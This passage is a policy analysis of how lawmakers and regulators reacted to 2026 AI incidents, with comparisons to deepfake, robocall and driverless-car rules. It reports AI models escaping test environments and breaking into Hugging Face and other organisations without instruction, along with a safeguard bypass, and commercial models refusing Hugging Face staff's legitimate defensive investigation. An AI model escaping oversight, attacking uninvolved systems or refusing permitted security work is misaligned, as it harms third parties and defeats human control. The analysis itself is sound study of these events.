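The order closely matches the danger that Mythos had demonstrated. Its classified tests cover only cyber abilities, although developers had also been warning about biological weapons, and most of its other provisions concern computer security. If addressing the cause of an alarm is a sign of learning, the order is evidence of some. It also suited a president who feared blame from both sides, since he could say that he had acted and that he had imposed nothing. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer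 of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubted that it would stay voluntary and warned that officials could extend their control to other aspects of AI.

Without Mythos, the administration would probably not have issued such an order in the spring of 2026. Ropes & Gray describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced AI models before release. But a similar alarm would probably have followed within months, because OpenAI was developing models with comparable abilities. Anthropic's announcement is therefore better evidence about the order's timing than about whether the government would ever have wanted one.

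### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his administration imposed a licence requirement on one company. By then Anthropic had released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 was available to the general public with safeguards that blocked the model's most dangerous cyber abilities.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at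 short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

When officials are in a hurry, they use whatever powers they have, even if Congress granted them for a different problem. The letter was of a kind the Commerce Department often sends privately to tell companies they need a licence for particular exports, mostly to keep advanced chips from China. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also published three opinions, the last in 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export, and a bill to give it power over such use was still before Congress. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

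Few outsiders could judge the danger, because the government published neither the letter nor its reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But it had acknowledged when it released Fable 5 that narrow ways around the safeguards would exist, and it argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

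Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the letter as another attempt to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that nobody had explained why the government singled out this company. OpenAI's comparable model faced no such letter, which is some evidence of punishment. Senior officials may also have feared blame, because a company had warned them about the bypass and they would have found it very hard to justify doing nothing if hackers had then used it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the cause was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and the public record doesn't settle it.

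The public learned of the bypass only when Anthropic announced the shutdown, so the bypass was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. But it is doubtful that officials would have reacted so strongly without the publicity in April. People find ways round AI models' safeguards all the time, and the government had never responded by restricting a model. Anthropic had spent two months explaining how dangerous Mythos would be in the wrong hands. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

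On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration then lifted the remaining controls and that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July. According to the German broadcaster DW's summary of a letter by Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Although the earlier order had asked developers to cooperate voluntarily, at least one was now cooperating under the threat of a ban.

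### The capability or the announcement?

Independent tests suggest that the April announcement was not mainly marketing. By May, OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos in cyber tasks, which means these abilities were real and spreading. Marcus objected that cheaper models could already do much of the same work in simplified conditions, but that is a reason for more concern, since nobody can withhold a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic still had something to gain from the publicity. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing around the beginning of June, after a funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

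Kahn reported in May that the government had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI had expanded access to GPT-5.5, a nearly equal model, without the same scrutiny. The difference suggests that officials were not responding to capability alone. Anthropic went first, refused a general release and quarreled with the administration, and any of these could explain the difference. ChatGPT similarly drew attention in 2022 to abilities that paying customers had already been using for months.

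At a conference in Dublin that June, Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that he put more weight on timing, public pressure, the media's reaction and the way shocks combine. By late June the government had begun to treat the two companies more alike. It asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and OpenAI agreed. Officials were applying what they had learned from Mythos to OpenAI's models before OpenAI had made any dramatic announcement of its own.

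## What did lawmakers do after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026?

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 widely available on 9 July 2026, after talks with the government about the model's safeguards. At about the same time, GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased model left the internal test environment where OpenAI was measuring their hacking abilities. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main website where developers share AI models. Claude Mythos had alarmed officials in April with its capabilities, but this time AI systems had broken into a company that had no part in the test.

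### The breach and the disclosures that followed

According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, the models first tried to leave the test environment around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. The memo calls this the first publicly known and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish by themselves.

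Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company had found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It had informed law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible and that it had deliberately left safeguards off for a test.

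Lawmakers reacted publicly after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, although they could have read about the intrusion five days earlier. The harm was the same on both dates, but now a famous company had accepted responsibility, which gave people somebody to blame. OpenAI also disclosed the more frightening fact that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so having somebody to blame may not fully explain the reaction.

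More disclosures followed over the next two months. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. In one of the earliest intrusions, an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

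| Developer | What its models entered | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Australian Medicare data portal, in June | September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI named on 21 July |
| OpenAI | Accounts on other outside services | 28 July |
| Anthropic | Three companies, and a fourth case later | 30 July to 9 September |
| OpenAI | Real outside accounts, during British government tests | 4 August |
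| Meta | One company | August |
| Google | Three companies | September |

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Many therefore happened before the breach that made people look for them.

Officials know about these cases mainly because the companies chose to publish them. Covino and colleagues note that no federal law requires developers to report incidents with internal models. They think state laws in California, Illinois and New York probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because it seems to fall below the laws' reporting thresholds. As far as the public record shows, officials and the public learned of OpenAI's role on the same day, which satisfies Birkland's last condition for a focusing event. The Medicare breach does not satisfy it, because the company knew before the government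 did.

### Statements, briefings and letters

Lawmakers began with public statements because these took almost no effort. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported on 22 July that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had called the breach "extremely alarming" and demanded compulsory independent testing. It also said that some security experts had thought regulation would require a "Three Mile Island for AI". The comparison fits in a way those experts may not have intended, since the reactor accident injured nobody and led Congress to pass few laws.

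The White House said little. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), an official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The administration had responded much more forcefully in June, when it restricted two Anthropic models although nobody had reported any harm. OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model, which left officials with less to restrict, and the administration was also on better terms with OpenAI than with Anthropic.

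Members of Congress then wrote to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in time. On 10 August, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent 23 questions, with answers due by 24 August, and called on OpenAI to release its logs and on Congress to hold hearings (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

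Several of Casar's questions are almost word for word the ones Covino and colleagues had suggested Congress ask. Both sets include whether the same versions of the models were "deployed internally for other purposes" and how often in the past year a model had exceeded its authorised limits. The think tank presumably supplied the wording. Policy entrepreneurs usually hope to get a law passed, but after an alarming event they can also help by giving busy legislators questions to ask.

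Both letters put the responsibility on OpenAI. No American agency had a duty to supervise a company's internal tests, so there was no obvious official to blame for missing the escape. In the expected-blame model, this means a low value of *a*, the chance that the public holds an official responsible. Senators did criticise the administration that month, but for its handling of new models. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner and four other Democrats complained that the administration treated new models unpredictably and had unclear standards for judging their risks. The Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) gave the administration 30 days to explain how it decides whether to restrict a model. The administration had already acted, and these senators wanted it to follow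 clearer rules.

### Had lawmakers already written the bills?

Members of Congress introduced three major AI bills between 21 and 23 July. At least two of the proposals predated the breach, so the dates alone don't show that it caused the bills.

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill on 21 July to require government testing of the most advanced models. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) had previewed it as part of his re-election campaign, without mentioning the breach, and Reuters reported that he had proposed the testing before OpenAI's admission that day. In his prepared speech he warned that governments often "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis". Within two days he was using the Hugging Face breach as an example. *Warner unveils AI legislative package* (Belmore, 2026) describes him telling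 Virginia reporters about it and saying that anyone not scared by it ought to be.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose text is date-stamped 2 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's admission. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page June draft and names four other House members who joined in releasing it. The same four co-sponsored the July bill.

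Before the breach, the draft bill already faced opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, as *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported in mid-June. In July the sponsors introduced only the part on oversight of frontier models, perhaps because a narrower bill would have fewer opponents. In their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), only one of the six sponsors, Erin Houchin of Indiana, referred directly to that week's breach. The breach may have influenced which week they chose, and it gave Houchin a better argument, but it did not produce the proposal.

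The AI Kill Switch Act is the bill that the breach is most likely to have prompted. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) linked the bill to the breach on the day it was introduced, and Lieu promoted it as a response to a model that had gone rogue.

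Yet the bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI's models escaped during a test and one of them was unreleased. Someone drafting a bill in response to the breach would be unlikely to exclude it on purpose, so Lieu and Moran may have had most of the text ready before the breach and lacked the time to change it.

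Two Senate proposals also predate the summer. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described such a bill in October 2025. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were reworking a bill that a committee had approved in the previous Congress.

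Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development, which goes much further than any of the July bills. Its sponsors had already called for strict rules, so the incidents may have changed what they thought they could propose publicly more than what they believed.

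| Proposal | Introduced | Older than the breach? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | 2025 | Yes | Not passed, despite a push for a vote in September |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | 21 July | Yes | Not passed |
| Obernolte–Trahan FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Yes, in draft | Not passed; sponsor has outlined a revision |
| Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Possibly | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
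| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Talks only, as of late September | Yes, in an earlier version | Not passed |
| Sanders–Casar ban | September | No | Not passed |

The breach therefore sped up some proposals at most, and it gave supporters of all of them a more compelling story to tell. Like Walter Jones's oil bill, most of the proposals came before the event that made them famous, though Warner's came only a few hours before.

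### Why Congress had passed nothing by the election

Congressional attention to AI peaked in mid-September, two months after the breach. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the urgency to recent "dire warnings from industry" about the national security risks of frontier models. The warnings seem to have moved legislators that month, though the July incidents had made such warnings easier to believe.

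For about a week, a law looked possible. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. On 14 September, Thune said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The next day, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged the window for action before the election "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. On 29 September, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that talks between Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, were at a standstill.

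President Trump was the largest obstacle to legislation. He called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A bill needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. In June he had signed an order inviting companies to cooperate, but a law would have bound both him and the companies.

Republican leaders also controlled which bills came to a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, saw no proposal ready for a vote and cited the short timetable and other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch that week had not discussed AI regulation in depth. Weaver would call this limiting the agenda.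 It also spared members a recorded vote that an opponent could use against them. Democrats tried to make inaction politically harder for Republicans. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards.

Supporters of regulation also disagreed with one another, and no bill had a critical mass of support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach, while Republicans wanted industry closely involved. The parties also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, a dispute that had held up oil legislation for fourteen years. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a short bill by unanimous consent that would require a kill switch that the companies themselves would control. He chose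 this approach because he thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely soon after.

The breach also lacked the kind of victim who changes votes. Hugging Face lost control of some data and credentials for a few days, and no member of the public is known to have been injured. Neither company called for more regulation. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Kahn and Forlini that the commercial models his staff tried to use to investigate the attack had refused because the work looked too much like hacking. His staff had turned instead to a Chinese model that they could run themselves, and he concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Hugging Face's main complaint was that safeguards were too strict, whereas the families bereaved by the Elixir deaths had been an argument for regulating drug companies.

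News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, which voters see on their monthly bills. In July, the House had also passed its annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212, with a small provision to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents inside the Pentagon. The programme would not cover the companies' own tests.

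By early December, less than five months after OpenAI's admission, there was still no federal law. This does not prove the breach had no effect, because even the Oil Pollution Act took almost seventeen months to become law after the Exxon Valdez spill.

### Agencies and foreign governments

Officials with existing legal powers did not have to wait for Congress. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation it had begun over the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

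The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can investigate whether the companies misled customers about safety, but it cannot set standards for testing dangerous models. The Commerce Department had stretched its export powers in a similar way in June. An investigation also lets an official who fears blame show concern immediately while postponing any decision about penalties. But a company must answer a subpoena, whereas OpenAI was free to ignore Casar's 23 questions.

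Most of the White House's other steps that July had started before OpenAI's admission. It announced its clearinghouse for software flaws on 14 July, as the June order required. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that officials were considering an independent regulator modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. By 27 July, Lau and colleagues note, the White House had sent developers a draft of its voluntary standards for comment. The breach gave officials another reason to continue with the plan that Mythos had prompted.

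Foreign responses also depended on existing law. On 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's admission, the European Commission gained powers under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The timing was a coincidence, since the EU had fixed the date years earlier. The Commission could use these powers only because European legislators had added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. By mid-October, The Next Web reported, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, so it may not cover the tests in which the models escaped.

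Australia's government had an unusually direct reason to react, since an OpenAI agent had entered one of its systems and the government had not known for about three months. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning tighter controls on AI but had not yet put them in place. Issuing an angry statement is much easier for a government than passing a law that a large American company opposes.

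### What the midterm elections changed

Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the November campaign. Candidates who had blocked AI bills therefore had little reason to think voters had punished them for it. But Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, so they will decide what Congress discusses. Their committee chairs will be able to hold the hearings Casar had asked for and issue subpoenas. Lieu won the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership on 18 November.

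Trump keeps his veto, so Democrats will find it much easier to investigate and hold votes than to pass laws. The votes could still matter, because legislators who could avoid the subject in 2026 may have to go on record in 2027, and a veto would expose the president to blame for any later failure. Opponents of regulation can now also point to the $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares that Smith reports in the days after the election. Investors had several worries at the time, but politicians who favour strict rules can now expect some blame when share prices fall.

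Cruz had said that any committee vote on an AI bill would have to wait for the outgoing Congress's remaining weeks in November and December, and Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass his kill switch bill then. The election also changed the bargaining, because Democrats who expect a better bill in January have less reason to accept a weak one before then. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes to the FRONTIER Act that moved it closer to what many Democrats wanted on state laws, but Broadband Breakfast found at the end of the month that no new text had followed.

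At the start of December, Congress passed a large bipartisan law to speed up permits for construction projects (White House, *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades*, 2026). Congress therefore had time to pass a major law when leaders of both parties and the president wanted one, but no AI safety bill had that support. Casar was already describing a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

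### Public opinion before and after the summer

In May, before these disclosures, a Future of Life Institute poll found that most Republican voters already wanted the government to test models before release. In September, after the summer's incidents, a Politico poll found that six in ten adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and that half wanted a pause in development. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites the September figures as evidence of widespread fear.

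These polls don't measure how much the breach changed opinion, because pollsters asked Republicans about testing in one and all adults about extinction and a pause in the other. Measuring the change would require asking similar people the same question in June and September. By September, people had also heard months of warnings from the companies themselves.

The polls make it harder to attribute the lack of a law to a lack of public support. But a majority can favour testing without many people choosing a candidate because of it, and legislators respond more to support that decides votes. Judging by the campaign, voters still had opinions about AI but seldom acted on them.

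### Did repeated incidents build pressure?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face breach might not bring regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American regulators. On this view, each incident adds to the pressure to regulate. But if AI agents break out every few weeks, legislators may come to treat each case as ordinary, as they do road crashes.

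Repeated incidents could build pressure on legislators to act, or legislators could get used to them and do less each time. The American record after July seems to fit the second possibility. Members introduced two House bills within two days of OpenAI's admission, but there was no similar response to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta or Google. The two House letters to Altman naturally concerned OpenAI, but the subcommittee did not mention Anthropic's admission in its letter, which it wrote the day after that admission. However, Congress was away for much of August and then preparing for an election, which could explain the difference just as well.

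Other evidence suggests that lawmakers were responding to an accumulation of incidents. In an August letter, Casar cited the British disclosure of 4 August to argue that the July breach was part of a wider problem. Proposals became stricter between June and September, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found a broader willingness to regulate in mid-September. The FTC and the European Commission were asking about several incidents at more than one company, which makes it harder for each company to call its own case a freak accident. Australia's strong reaction came after many other intrusions had been in the news.

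The incidents seem to have had a cumulative effect on people who were already worried or who had powers to use, but not on the leaders who control votes in Congress. The location of an intrusion also mattered. Australian ministers had more reason to care about an intrusion into one Medicare portal than about intrusions into several American companies, just as Congress had cared more about an oil spill in Alaska than about larger spills abroad.

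Any count of incidents depends on what companies disclose, and the events of 2026 gave them reasons to disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic received subpoenas after publishing accounts of their own failures, while a company that kept quiet would have avoided subpoenas unless someone found out. If developers report fewer intrusions in 2027, legislators could mistake the drop in reporting for an improvement in safety.

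## Which harms from AI have brought rules quickly, and why?

Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes, but a year later it passed none in the months after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Regulators have sometimes restricted an AI product within days. A binding rule can be a new statute, an agency's decision that an old statute covers AI, or an order to a single company. An agency can issue an order in an afternoon, while a statute may take years, so the speed of a response means little unless the reader knows what kind of rule it produced.

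### Sexual deepfakes

A *deepfake* is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, each learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them and other girls. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) reports that social media platforms and school boards responded to their complaints with silence or indifference. Berry's mother went to the office of her senator, Ted Cruz, whose staff drafted a bill. Cruz told reporters that Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to remove the image of Berry (Fortune, 2025).

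President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, about 19 months after the two girls learned of the images. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal part took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare. In August 2026, the Act was still the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected AI bills in Congress.

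The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2. Twelve organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, had warned senators that people could use the removal process to suppress lawful speech. Other critics feared that Trump would use his power over the FTC, which enforces the platforms' duties, against people who criticised him. Democrats on a House committee worried that the weakened agency couldn't keep up with the requests. But these critics had little power to block a bill, and companies with more power, including Meta and Snapchat, supported it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that also backed the bill, told Chow that the companies did so partly because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

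Sympathetic victims only partly explain the Act's success. Within days of fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spreading online in January 2024, senators introduced a different bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. Chow reports that it seemed the more likely of the two to pass while Joe Biden was president. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but by August it still wasn't law. Swift was far more famous than Berry or Mani, so a victim's fame was evidently not the most important factor in whether a bill became law.

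As chair of the Senate Commerce Committee from January 2025, Cruz could get the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he sponsored, onto the agenda. In March Melania Trump, the president's wife, held a press conference with Berry, Mani and other victims. Cruz's spokesperson said that the biggest challenge with such bills was getting time for a vote, and that Melania Trump's support had sped up action in the House. The bill had already lost several months for a reason unrelated to deepfakes. In December 2024 legislators put it into a larger spending deal, which collapsed after Donald Trump and Elon Musk urged Republicans to reject it.

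The Act looks more like credit claiming than blame avoidance. Legislators could appear publicly with the people they had helped, which is rare for a safety rule. The Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk* credits four victims and advocates by name. Fear of blame may still explain the lopsided vote, because anyone who voted against the bill would have had to defend that vote to the victims' families.

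South Korea acted much faster. In late August 2024, media reported that sexual deepfakes of Korean women were circulating in Telegram chat groups. Women took their photographs off social media and held rallies, and President Yoon Suk Yeol told officials to "root out these digital sexual crimes". The communications regulator held an urgent meeting on 28 August, and 29 days later the National Assembly passed a bill against buying, saving or watching sexual deepfakes. Offenders face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, about $22,600, according to The Star's *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024).

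The Assembly could move quickly because it was extending an existing law. South Korea already punished making sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them with up to five years in prison. There were also many victims. In the first eight months of 2024, 781 people asked one support centre for help with deepfakes, and 288 of them were minors (The Korea Herald, *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults*, 2024). The new penalties applied to people who watched the images in private, few of whom would have lobbied openly against the bill.

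The EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, often called "nudify" apps. The ban came after users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, made such images early in 2026, causing outrage in many countries. EU negotiators agreed to the ban in May. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers systems that companies sell for this purpose or without reasonable safeguards against it. EU governments gave final approval on 29 June, about six months after the outrage began, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

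The ban came quickly in large part because the EU was already amending its AI Act to simplify it and delay some of its duties, so negotiators could add the ban to a law that was about to pass. Members of the European Parliament had backed their version of the package by 569 votes to 45, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. That vote doesn't show how many members supported the ban itself, because anyone who wanted the delays had to accept the ban too.

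In the United States, the FTC has written to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, complaining that they gave victims no way to request the removal of images and warning of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't ban the tools, so a company could comply by removing images promptly and still sell the software that made them.

### The robocall that imitated President Biden

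On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in a voice like Joe Biden's. It told them to save their vote for November, wrongly implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" already covered such calls. The FCC reasoned in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking.

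The FCC issued its ruling 18 days after the calls, but it had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, when it said that voice cloning seemed to fall under the 1991 law. On 16 January, five days before the New Hampshire calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this. USTelecom, which represents telephone companies, also urged it to do so, and nobody who commented opposed the conclusion. Without the fake Biden calls, the FCC would probably have issued much the same ruling that year, though perhaps some weeks later and with far less publicity.

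The FCC announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls "illegal", but such calls remain legal if the caller has the recipient's consent and meets certain other conditions, according to a law firm's alert, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). The FCC also did not need the ruling to punish the people responsible. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who arranged the calls, $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, agreed to pay $1 million. Inside Global Tech (2024) notes that the FCC accused neither of breaking the 1991 law. The FCC proceeded against Kramer under a separate law against falsifying caller ID.

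Kramer said he made the calls to prompt stricter regulation of AI deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*. He had an obvious interest in claiming a good motive. If he was sincere, he achieved less than he wanted, because the ruling applies to phone calls, not to deepfakes in general.

### Driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars and can suspend a company's permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over, stopped on top of her and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later.

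The DMV acted partly because it thought Cruise had misled it. Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the DMV accused the company of leaving out the attempt to pull over, while Cruise said it had shared the full video. Being misled would make any regulator trust a company less, but it also increases the regulator's risk of blame, since people would ask why it had believed the company. San Francisco's government had also asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares responsibility for driverless taxis, to set safety requirements before allowing more of them. After another serious accident, the city could have pointed to that request.

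The restriction on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, followed incidents in which nobody was hurt. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, and a video of an officer swerving in front of it circulated widely. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it proved that its cars could detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order became public only on 17 November.

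These incidents were the latest of many. Waymo had suspended freeway rides in May and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents involving closed construction zones, and the DMV had imposed its own restrictions after incidents on 18 May. Freeway rides resumed in late July. A DMV spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) that the November incidents had happened despite those earlier measures. In April the DMV had adopted regulations that, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let it limit where a company's cars drive, how fast and in what weather, so it could close the freeways to Waymo and leave its city service running.

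Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents", but it cooperated, and it stopped freeway rides in other states too, where the DMV has no authority. A company that needs a regulator's permission to operate has good reason not to fight that regulator in public. Waymo also says its cars are involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure covers all its driverless miles, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about freeway safety.

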